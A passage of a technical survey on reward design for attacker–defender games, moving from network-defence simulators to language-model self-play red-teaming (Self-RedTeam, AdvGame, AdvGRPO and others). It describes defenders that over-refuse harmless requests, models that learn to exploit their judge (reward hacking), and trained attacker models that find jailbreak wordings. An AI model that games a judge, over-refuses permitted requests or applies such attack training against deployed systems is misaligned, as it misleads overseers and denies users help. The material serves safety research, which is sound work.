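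A defender that minimizes its own worst-case loss guards the second target, so that it can never lose more than 2. But the attacker always does better at the first target, so it attacks there and the defender loses 1. A defender trained on the negative of the attacker's payoff guards the first target and loses nothing.

The designer therefore has to decide whether the attacker's reward should measure damage to the owner or what attackers want. Rewarding damage protects the owner against attackers with any motive, but may make the defender too cautious. The defence can be more efficient if the reward accurately measures what attackers want, but if that measure is wrong, the guarantee may not cover the owner's losses. The reversed reward gives both benefits only when the two measures agree.

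### Ordinary users and third players

A real network also has ordinary users, and the defence may harm them as well as attacks. Suppose one connection in 1,000 is an attack. Blocking an attack prevents 100 units of harm to the owner, and blocking an ordinary user causes 1. For every 1,000 connections, a defender that blocks everything prevents 100 units of harm and causes 999. It would still get the highest possible reward under the reversed sign, just as a chatbot rewarded only for avoiding harmful answers would if it refused every request.

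*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models attack detection with ordinary users as well as attackers. The defender sees a pattern of behaviour and classifies it as an attack or normal use. An attacker receives a reward that depends on the pattern it chose, minus a fixed penalty if the defender detects it. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's payoff, multiplied by the probability that an attacker is present, minus the expected loss from false alarms.

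In equilibrium, the defender randomises between simple rules that flag any pattern whose reward to an attacker is above a threshold. The attacker imitates ordinary users, but only within the patterns that give it the highest reward. Dritsoula and colleagues argue that classifiers designed on a plain zero-sum assumption are too pessimistic and perform worse as a result. In this model, a defender with no penalty for false alarms could flag everything.

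A designer can keep a game two-sided by counting ordinary users' losses as the defender's. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2025) does this in CAGE 4, a network simulator in which several defenders protect different parts of a network. Blocking traffic can stop an attacker but also disrupts ordinary users, and the defenders lose reward when users can't reach a service. Singh and colleagues describe the rewards as zero-sum. This suits their attacker, which tries to degrade services. It wouldn't suit a thief, who would be rewarded whenever the defender blocked a user by mistake, despite gaining nothing from it.

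A third player with its own goals causes a deeper problem, because being zero-sum barely constrains a three-player game. For example, battle of the sexes becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander who makes no choices and receives minus the couple's total payoff, but the couple still have three equilibria with different payoffs.

Cai, Candogan and colleagues study a more restricted case in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*. Each player plays separate two-player games against others, and its payoff is the sum of the results. The payoffs of all players add up to zero. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find an equilibrium of such a game efficiently. But a player's payoff may still differ between equilibria, strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together, and an equilibrium strategy may not give its player the best guaranteed payoff. Several attackers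 are less of a problem if they share one reward and coordinate fully, because they then act as a single player.

### Access to the attacker's reward

In a simulator, the program that calculates the attacker's reward can read which machines have been captured, so it can penalise the defender for a capture the defender has not noticed. This is useful in CAGE 4, for example, where defenders have to monitor and analyse machines to find out which ones the attacker controls.

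In a real network, nobody records the attacker's reward, and the owner may never find out about a break-in. A defender trained in a simulator can still operate there, because its policy needs only observations. But it can't keep training the same way on live attacks unless the owner finds another measure of the attacker's success.

Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that defenders generally don't know an attacker's payoffs exactly. One approach is to model several possible kinds of attacker and assign a probability to each. The algorithms they describe for finding the defender's best strategy in these models were practical only for small security games.

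### Adding the defender's costs

The most direct fix is to subtract the defender's costs from its reversed reward. In the shutdown example, the defender then makes the right choice. But the game is now general-sum, so the minimax guarantees usually no longer hold.

There is a useful exception. In the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, the cost of false alarms depends on the defender's rule and on ordinary users, but not on the attacker's choice. They show that the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. Write $U(x,y)$ for the attacker's payoff and $C(y)$ for a cost that depends only on the defender's strategy $y$. The designer can add the cost to the attacker's payoff:

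$$\text{attacker: } U(x,y) + C(y) \qquad\qquad \text{defender: } -U(x,y) - C(y).$$

The attacker cannot influence $C(y)$, so adding it to the attacker's reward leaves the attacker's best responses unchanged. The new game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria as the game where only the defender's payoff includes the cost. The defender's guarantee now covers its own costs as well as the attacker's gains. The shutdown cost in the two-route example meets this condition, because the owner loses 0.5 whichever route the attacker takes. Rewarding the attacker for a shutdown therefore does no harm in this game, even if the attacker only wants to get in.

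This usually stops working in games with many steps. A defender shuts down the network in response to what it observes, so an attacker can increase the defender's penalty for shutdowns by generating suspicious activity. Giving the attacker a matching reward would encourage it to provoke shutdowns, but without that reward the game remains general-sum. The better choice depends on whether real attackers would welcome an outage.

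The designer also has to set the penalties for actions, and these can go wrong in the same ways as checkpoint rewards. In Cyberwheel's standard settings, the defender loses 20 for placing a decoy and 1 for removing one. Mukherjee and colleagues instead rewarded one "proactive" defender with 20 for placing a decoy, plus a recurring 2, and penalized it 10 for removing one, plus a recurring 2. If the recurring amounts cancel, a defender that keeps placing and removing a decoy gains 10 each time it does both, whether or not it stops an attack.

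### Limiting what the defender may do

The designer can limit the use of a disruptive action instead of penalizing it in the reward. Suppose the defender may shut the network down at most 20% of the time. The rewards still add up to zero, and the defender has fewer strategies to choose from. The minimax theorem still holds here because any mixture of two permitted strategies is also permitted.

The defender will use its whole allowance, since every shutdown reduces the attacker's reward. The attacker then succeeds 24% of the time, and the owner's average loss is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34. With constant monitoring, the average loss would have been 0.3. The limit prevents the worst result, a permanent shutdown, but the defender's reward still doesn't include the owner's loss from a shutdown.

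In games with many steps, training programs often enforce a limit with a penalty, which can make the game general-sum again, as in MARLon.

*Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes adjusting the reward automatically while keeping the game zero-sum. An inner program finds the equilibrium for the current reward. An outer program calculates how a small change in the reward would move that equilibrium, then changes the reward to improve a separate objective that the designer chooses. In the shutdown example, the objective could be the owner's total loss. The outer program could give the attacker more than 0.3 for every shutdown, and the defender would then prefer to monitor.

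Wang and colleagues tested the method in two simulated games, where it improved the designer's objective with fewer samples than a method that only tries different rewards. Its main drawback is heavy computation, because the inner program must solve the game again after each change. The designer still has to write down the owner's costs to define the objective.

### Regret instead of a reversed reward

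Even when two sides are fully opposed, a reversed reward can produce an opponent too strong to learn from. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to find a goal in a grid while an adversary placed the walls, the goal and the agent's starting position. If the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, the adversary has an incentive to build mazes with no route to the goal, from which the agent learns nothing useful.

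Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with a simulated hopping robot. Their adversary applied forces to the robot's joints, and the limit on those forces rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the limit reached 100%, an adversary trained on the reversed reward drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

Their alternative, PAIRED, uses *regret*, the difference between the return an agent gets and the best return it could have got in the same environment. The best possible return is usually unknown, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent. The agent that the designer wants to train is the *protagonist*, and the second agent is the *antagonist*. Each round of training goes as follows:

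1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The training program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The learning algorithm updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase regret, and the protagonist to reduce it.

Suppose the adversary can choose between three mazes:

| Maze | Protagonist's return | Antagonist's return | Adversary's reward with the sign reversed | Adversary's reward with regret |
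|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficult | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

The impossible maze scores higher for the adversary under the reversed reward, but the difficult maze, which the protagonist can learn to solve, scores higher under regret. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find harder mazes that the antagonist can still solve.

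PAIRED still uses a zero-sum game, but the two sides now compete over regret, with the protagonist on one side and the adversary and antagonist as a team on the other. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the team's joint strategy is a best response, the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret. They also show that this policy succeeds in every solvable environment if a single policy can do so and the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than the variation in reward within either.

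The trained agents were tested on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In the maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained with a reversed reward and none for agents trained on random layouts. In the one called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did. PAIRED agents did clearly better than the others but still failed most attempts on both mazes.

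A network designer could adapt the method by training two defenders against the same attacks and rewarding the attacker for attacks that only one of them can stop. This would change what the main defender learns to prioritise. Suppose a cautious policy loses 9 in a severe attack and 5 in a mild one, while a flexible policy loses 10 and 0. If the defender has to choose one, the reversed reward favours the cautious policy because its worst loss is smaller. Regret favours the flexible policy because it is at most 1 worse than the cautious one, which can be 5 worse than the flexible one.

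Using regret requires training a second defender, and the estimate of regret depends on that defender's skill. If neither defender can stop an attack, the attacker gets no reward for it, even if a better defender could have stopped it. Regret also doesn't add penalties that the original reward left out. If the second defender shuts the network down while the main defender monitors it, the main defender has a regret of 0.3 and learns to shut the network down as well.

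## Attacker and defender language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for harmful help, but people keep finding wordings that get around this training. Researchers call the search for such wordings red-teaming, and several groups now automate it by training two language models against each other. One writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and the other answers them. A third model, the *judge*, supplies the rewards. A typical round goes as follows:

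1. The training program picks a seed request, which its dataset labels as harmful or harmless.
2. The attacker rewrites the request.
3. The defender answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the original.
4. The judge scores the exchange, and the learning algorithm updates one or both models.

A network simulator can check whether the attacker has captured a machine, but here the reward is a score from another model, the judge, so either side can also gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The harmless requests represent those of ordinary users, so that refusing everything is not the defender's best policy.

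Companies already use this kind of training on large models. La Malfa and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI report by Wallace and colleagues, who trained a system called GPT-Red through self-play between an attacker and a defender. OpenAI then used GPT-Red in the adversarial training of GPT-5.6.

### A zero-sum reward that includes harmless requests

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. A judge gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the defender's answer is harmful, and whether that answer is a refusal.

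The defender gains $h$ for a safe answer and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $r$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses $r$ for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of both amounts.

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h + r$ | $-h - r$ |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | $h - r$ | $-h + r$ |
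| Harmful | Harmful | $-h - r$ | $h + r$ |
| Harmless | Safe, and not a refusal | $h + r$ | $-h - r$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $h - r$ | $-h + r$ |

If half the prompts are harmless, a defender that refuses everything earns $h$ on average, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts earns $h + r$. The attacker also has a reason to make harmless prompts look dangerous, since it gets a higher reward when the defender refuses them.

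Two smaller rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles earn one for keeping their private reasoning separate from their public text, and the attacker earns the other if its rewritten prompt stays in the same category as the seed, harmful or harmless.

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe answer to every prompt. In the simplified game they analyse, the defender gets −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a refusal, and at least 0 for any other safe answer. If the defender gave a harmful answer to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's reward at −1. The defender could then raise its reward to 0 by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium.

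The two smaller rewards are not part of that game. Liu and colleagues interpret them as penalties that approximate rules about which policies are allowed, including a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They state that the proof still applies word for word, but it compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which this rule forbids. The proof would need a different comparison, such as a defender that refuses only harmful prompts. The theorem also assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, and it does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

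Liu and colleagues trained five models on 26,000 requests from the WildJailbreak collection, half of them harmful. They then tested the models on several sets of prompts, including adversarial ones from WildJailbreak. Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 37.2% of these adversarial prompts, down from 74.2% before training. It still answered 96.9% of the collection's harmless prompts, down from 99.2%.

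Training against a learning attacker seems to have helped the defender. When Liu and colleagues trained the defender on a fixed set of attacks instead, 50.5% of the adversarial WildJailbreak prompts succeeded. On another benchmark, DAN, attack success rates were similar, at 10.4% with fixed attacks and 10.6% with self-play. A learning defender also kept the attacker's methods varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

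The defenders were weaker against multi-turn attacks, which the training did not include. One automated multi-turn attack succeeded 76% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-14B and 66% of the time after Self-RedTeam training.

The figures for Qwen2.5-14B come from a version also trained on examples of ordinary conversation. Reinforcement learning alone gave a safer model, with 27.2% of the adversarial WildJailbreak prompts succeeding, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o on a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the conversation examples raised it to 38.1%. The loss may be partly because the reward does not measure the quality of an answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a version trained on the same game without private reasoning kept a win rate of 37.7%.

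### When nonsense counts as a successful attack

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the attacker's reward should not be the negative of the defender's. Their method, AdvGame, starts with a judge that checks responses to harmless requests for *compliance*, meaning a direct and useful answer. It checks responses to harmful requests for *deflection*, meaning a readable answer that offers safe, related information without giving what was requested.

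If the attacker's reward is the negative of these scores, the attacker can succeed by making the defender produce nonsense, which is neither a good deflection nor a useful answer. The judge's instructions assign unreadable text a deflection score of 0 to 2 out of 10, the same range as a direct answer to a harmful request, so the attacker would gain little by doing anything harder.

AdvGame instead swaps the two scores. On a harmful request, the attacker earns the compliance score, and on a harmless one it earns the deflection score. It therefore has to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. The table shows the difference for a harmful request, with made-up scores:

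| Defender's answer | Deflection score (defender's reward) | Compliance score | Attacker's reward with the sign reversed | Attacker's reward with the scores swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe redirection | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Nonsense | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Full harmful answer | 1 | 9 | −1 | 9 |

With the sign reversed, the attacker earns as much from nonsense as from a full harmful answer, whereas with the scores swapped, it earns no more from nonsense than from a safe redirection. In this example, the two sides' rewards after the swap add up to 10 for a redirection or a harmful answer but only 2 for nonsense. Nonsense is therefore a loss for both sides, and the game would be constant-sum if the defender never produced it.

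The objection applies less clearly to Self-RedTeam, which Paulus and colleagues give as their example of a zero-sum game. Self-RedTeam's judge does not score deflection. If it labels nonsense as safe and not a refusal, a nonsensical answer to a harmless prompt gives the attacker its worst reward, $-h-r$. On a harmful prompt, nonsense gives the attacker $r-h$, better than a refusal but worse than a harmful answer. Whether the attacker wins when the defender answers with nonsense therefore depends on how the designer scores nonsense as well as on the reversed sign.

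### Keeping the attacker on the subject

AdvGame's judge compares the defender's answer with the original request and does not receive the attacker's rewritten prompt, which gives the attacker fewer chances to manipulate the judge. But the attacker could still exploit this setup by replacing a harmless request with another harmless request on a different topic. The defender would answer the new request helpfully, and the answer would look like a deflection to the judge.

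A separate faithfulness check closes this loophole by testing whether each rewritten prompt keeps the meaning of the original. For each request, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender writes two answers to each prompt that passes. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, and the defender learns to prefer it. If both prompts pass, the judge compares the two winning answers by how well they serve the attacker's goal, and the attacker learns to prefer the more successful prompt. If only one prompt passes, the attacker learns to prefer that one. If neither passes, the program skips the request.

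AdvGame is general-sum, but Paulus and colleagues show that it has only one equilibrium. Their objective penalises each model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, so the defender, which moves second, has a single best way to answer each prompt. The attacker therefore faces a fixed defender and also has a single best policy.

In this argument, the defender's best answer can depend on the original request, but the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best answer depends on how often each case occurs, which depends on the attacker's policy. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the defender has to infer the original request from the prompt.

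### How much of the gain comes from the reward

On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam. The table includes fixed adversarial prompts from two benchmarks, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and two automated attacks, PAIR and GCG, which adapt to the model under test. The last row shows a version of AdvGame trained on a score for each answer instead of comparisons between answers.

| Defender | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | PAIR attacks that succeed | GCG attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
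|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame, comparisons | 4.7% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% |
| AdvGame, scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 15.0% | 32.9% | 93.6% |

GCG is the exception, where Self-RedTeam does slightly better. GCG produces unreadable text, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately kept their attacker's prompts close to readable language, so their defender was not trained on such text. They suggest filtering out unreadable prompts separately.

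On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 25.0% to 7.4%, compared with 14.9% for Self-RedTeam. But the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. With Self-RedTeam, it fell to 72.8%, although Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their version of the same model. Paulus and colleagues trained their copy of the Self-RedTeam model from the public code and tested it with a different judge, and either difference could explain the gap.

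These results do not show how much the swapped reward contributed, because the two methods differ in many other ways. AdvGame uses separate models for the two roles, a larger judge, comparisons instead of scores, and a different learning algorithm. Each AdvGame run also took up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with about two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type for Self-RedTeam.

The ablations in the AdvGame paper vary the judge, the attacker's training and how the models generate their practice data, but none changes only the attacker's reward from swapped to reversed. The closest available test is Self-RedTeam against the version of AdvGame that trained on scores, which still used swapped rewards and separate models. On HarmBench, 14.9% of attacks succeeded against that version and 16.8% against Self-RedTeam, so most of AdvGame's advantage on that benchmark disappeared when it trained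 on scores instead of comparisons. A larger advantage remained on WildJailbreak and against PAIR, which could come from the swapped reward, the separate models or the extra training.

Paulus and colleagues also found that a smaller judge, or one that gave scores instead of comparisons, led to higher rewards in training but a worse defender. They suspect the models learned to exploit the judge.

Paulus and colleagues object to sharing one model between the attacker and defender because the two roles' updates can interfere, but this interference may be small. La Malfa and colleagues measured it by calculating both updates for the same conversations with a shared Qwen3.6-35B model. On harmful requests, the updates pulled in opposite directions in 66% of conversations, against 50% expected by chance, but they overlapped very little. Averaged over harmful and harmless requests, the conflict removed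 about 0.9% of the combined update's squared length. Paulus and colleagues also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is itself unsafe to deploy as the defender, which this measurement does not address.

### Refusing everything

La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender can play an equilibrium policy and still help nobody. In their game, the defender's highest possible reward is 0, which it gets when a conversation ends without harm. They assume that a conversation consisting only of refusals is never harmful, so a defender that always refuses gets 0 against every attacker. Every attacker policy also earns 0 against this defender, so every one is a best response to it. Always refusing is therefore an equilibrium policy.

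The same policy appears in the Self-RedTeam proof as the safe alternative that any equilibrium defender must match. Self-RedTeam's actual reward avoids the problem by penalizing refusals of harmless prompts. But this penalty lets the defender accept some harm in exchange for more helpfulness, at a rate that depends on the sizes of the rewards.

La Malfa and colleagues propose a constraint instead. The designer keeps only the defenders that never allow harm, whatever the attacker does. Among these, the designer chooses the one with the greatest worst-case helpfulness across all kinds of harmless conversation.

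A defender that remembers too little of the conversation may be unable to meet this constraint and still be useful. When an attacker spreads a request over several turns, the same question can be harmless in one conversation but complete a harmful request in another. A defender that sees only the latest prompt has to treat both cases alike, so it must refuse the harmless user to be certain of stopping the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues prove that remembering a fixed number of recent prompts is not enough in general, because the important information may have come before them. A running record of the conversation can be enough if the defender can always use it to tell which requests are safe to answer, and if useful answers are among the safe ones.

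Real monitors make mistakes. If a monitor passes an unsafe request with probability at most $\delta$ on each turn, the chance that a conversation of $N$ turns ends in harm is at most $N\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and ten turns, this bound is 10%. Wrongly flagging harmless requests does less damage in long conversations. If each turn adds separately to helpfulness, a false-alarm rate of at most 5% removes at most 5% of the helpfulness, however long the conversation is.

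### Paying for progress towards harm

La Malfa and colleagues trained their models with ordinary rewards rather than the constraint. After each of the defender's answers, a judge rates from 0 to 100 how far the conversation has progressed towards the harmful goal. The attacker earns 1.5 times the change in this score, divided by 100, and the defender receives the negative of that amount. If the score rises from 0 to 20, then to 60, then to 90, the attacker earns 0.3, 0.6 and 0.45. Both sides also receive a reward based on the judge's final verdict.

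The reward resembles a potential-based one but departs from the shaping theorem in two ways. First, the theorem requires the score to end at a fixed value, but here the attacker keeps any progress it has made. In the example it keeps 1.35, and it would still keep 0.9 if the attack stalled at 60.

Second, the learning algorithm credits each turn only with its own reward. A question that makes a later success possible therefore gets no credit unless the judge raises the score immediately. A deduction at the end would not fix the first problem, because it would count only against the final turn.

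The progress rewards cancel between the two sides, but the verdict rewards may not. La Malfa and colleagues calculate the common part, which is half the sum of the two sides' rewards:

| Verdict on a malicious conversation | Common part |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeded | 0 |
| The attack made partial progress | 0.10 |
| The defender refused a real attack | −0.15 |
| The attacker posed no real threat | −0.50 |

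The last verdict addresses the problem of defenders that score well only because their attackers are weak. A common part of −0.50 means the two rewards add up to −1, so the defender receives 1 less than it would if its reward were simply the attacker's with the sign reversed.

The spread of the common part limits how far training can drift from a zero-sum game. The paper gives the spread as 0.50, but the values run from −0.50 to 0.10, so it should be 0.60. At any equilibrium of the training game, neither side could gain more than 0.60 by switching policy in the zero-sum game left after removing the common part. This limit is loose because the progress score can contribute at most 1.5.

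In harmless conversations, the defender earns 1 for a helpful answer, and the attacker gets −1 whether the defender helps or refuses. The attacker therefore has no incentive to provoke refusals, whereas in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame it does.

La Malfa and colleagues trained three models and tested each side against an untrained opponent, using 100 malicious requests that they had kept out of training:

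| Model | Attack success before training | With a trained attacker | With a trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% |

Both roles improved in all three models, but the defenders also refused more harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, training reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 42.1% to 36.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. Some of Gemma's improvement may reflect a general reluctance to answer. There is stronger evidence that Qwen learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since the success rate of attacks fell from 15.4% to 7.3% while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%.

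The paper also reports improvements on the AdvBench benchmark, which its main text treats as unseen. According to its appendix, 475 of the 520 AdvBench goals were in the training set, so those results are weak evidence of improvement on new requests. Against a different kind of multi-turn attack, Gemma's defender reduced the success rate from 73% to 61%, but the other two models showed no clear improvement.

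La Malfa and colleagues also played the trained models against each other for the best Qwen checkpoint. Over 1,040 goals, half of them from AdvBench, the untrained attacker succeeded 18.6% of the time against the untrained defender and 8.2% against the trained one. The trained attacker succeeded 23.5% of the time against the untrained defender and 10.9% against the trained one. Training the defender therefore reduced the success rate of both attackers. But the trained attacker had learned alongside the defender, and a new one trained against the finished defender might do better.

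### Separate scores for separate goals

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept opposing rewards for harmful requests but rewarded answers to harmless ones separately. In its method, AdvGRPO, a judge gives each of the defender's answers to harmful requests an attack score $A$ between 0 and 1. The attacker earns $A$ and the defender earns $1 - A$. Harmless requests go straight to the defender, which earns a helpfulness score for its answers. The attacker has no part in these requests, so it cannot gain by provoking refusals.

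This reward avoids giving the attacker an incentive to produce nonsense because the designer starts from the attacker's reward instead of the defender's. An answer scores highly on $A$ only if it is on the subject and is also harmful or detailed, so nonsense earns the attacker almost nothing. But nonsense earns the defender almost the full reward, so the defender now has an incentive to produce it when a request looks like an attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against one version of this by giving the defender zero if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are in a non-Latin script.

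The attacker also receives a score for whether its prompt keeps to the harmful goal, follows its instructions and makes sense. This gives an unskilled attacker something to learn from before any attack succeeds. Attackers that reason before writing get a third score for reasoning that is concise and stays on the task. Only the attacker receives these two extra scores, so the full game is not zero-sum.

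When a reward combines several scores, the one that varies most can dominate training. AdvGRPO makes several attempts at each request and calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing it with the others in its group. Suppose the attack scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the prompt scores have one of 0.3. If the two are uncorrelated and simply added, the attack score accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the total, and the attacker learns mainly to raise its prompt score. AdvGRPO therefore rescales each score to the same spread within the group before adding them, so that both affect the update.

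In multi-turn conversations, the attacker earns an attack score for every answer. Training treats each turn as a separate example, so the attacker can't collect more reward by prolonging a conversation. As in La Malfa and colleagues' method, an early turn gets no direct credit for a later success it makes possible. The prompt score partly compensates for this because it measures how well the attacker's prompts build on each other.

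Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the attacker alone before introducing the defender. They found that the defender otherwise dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Using a model without safety training as the attacker would not have been enough. Such models succeeded in 11.5% to 55.0% of HarmBench attacks on GPT-4.1, compared with 69.5% to 91.0% for the trained attackers.

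The finished Qwen2.5-7B defender was safer when it had trained against a larger attacker, but it also refused more:

| Defender | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% |
| Trained against a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% |
| Trained against a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% |

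Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that their AdvGRPO defenders answer more of the harmless but dangerous-looking requests in XSTest than AdvGame's defenders do. However, they took AdvGame's figures from its paper, which used a different testing setup. The same original model answered 95.6% of the requests in their tests and 82.4% in the AdvGame paper. Compared with the original model in each paper, AdvGame's defender answered 1.2 percentage points fewer requests, while AdvGRPO's answered no fewer with the smaller attacker and 2.0 points fewer with the larger one. The two methods therefore perform about equally on XSTest.

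Bullwinkel and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, with three runs for each version. The average success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1% without the attacker's early training, and to 30.4% without the separate rescaling. The standard deviations across runs were about 17 and 15 percentage points, so three runs are too few to show how much either part helps.

AdvGRPO's attacker gradually settled on a narrow range of approaches, unlike Self-RedTeam's. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may explain why their defender did less well on DAN, where even the better version gave a harmful answer to 24.0% of prompts. They tried two methods to keep the attacker's word choices varied, but its main strategy stayed the same. They suggest also rewarding the attacker for strategies it has not used before.
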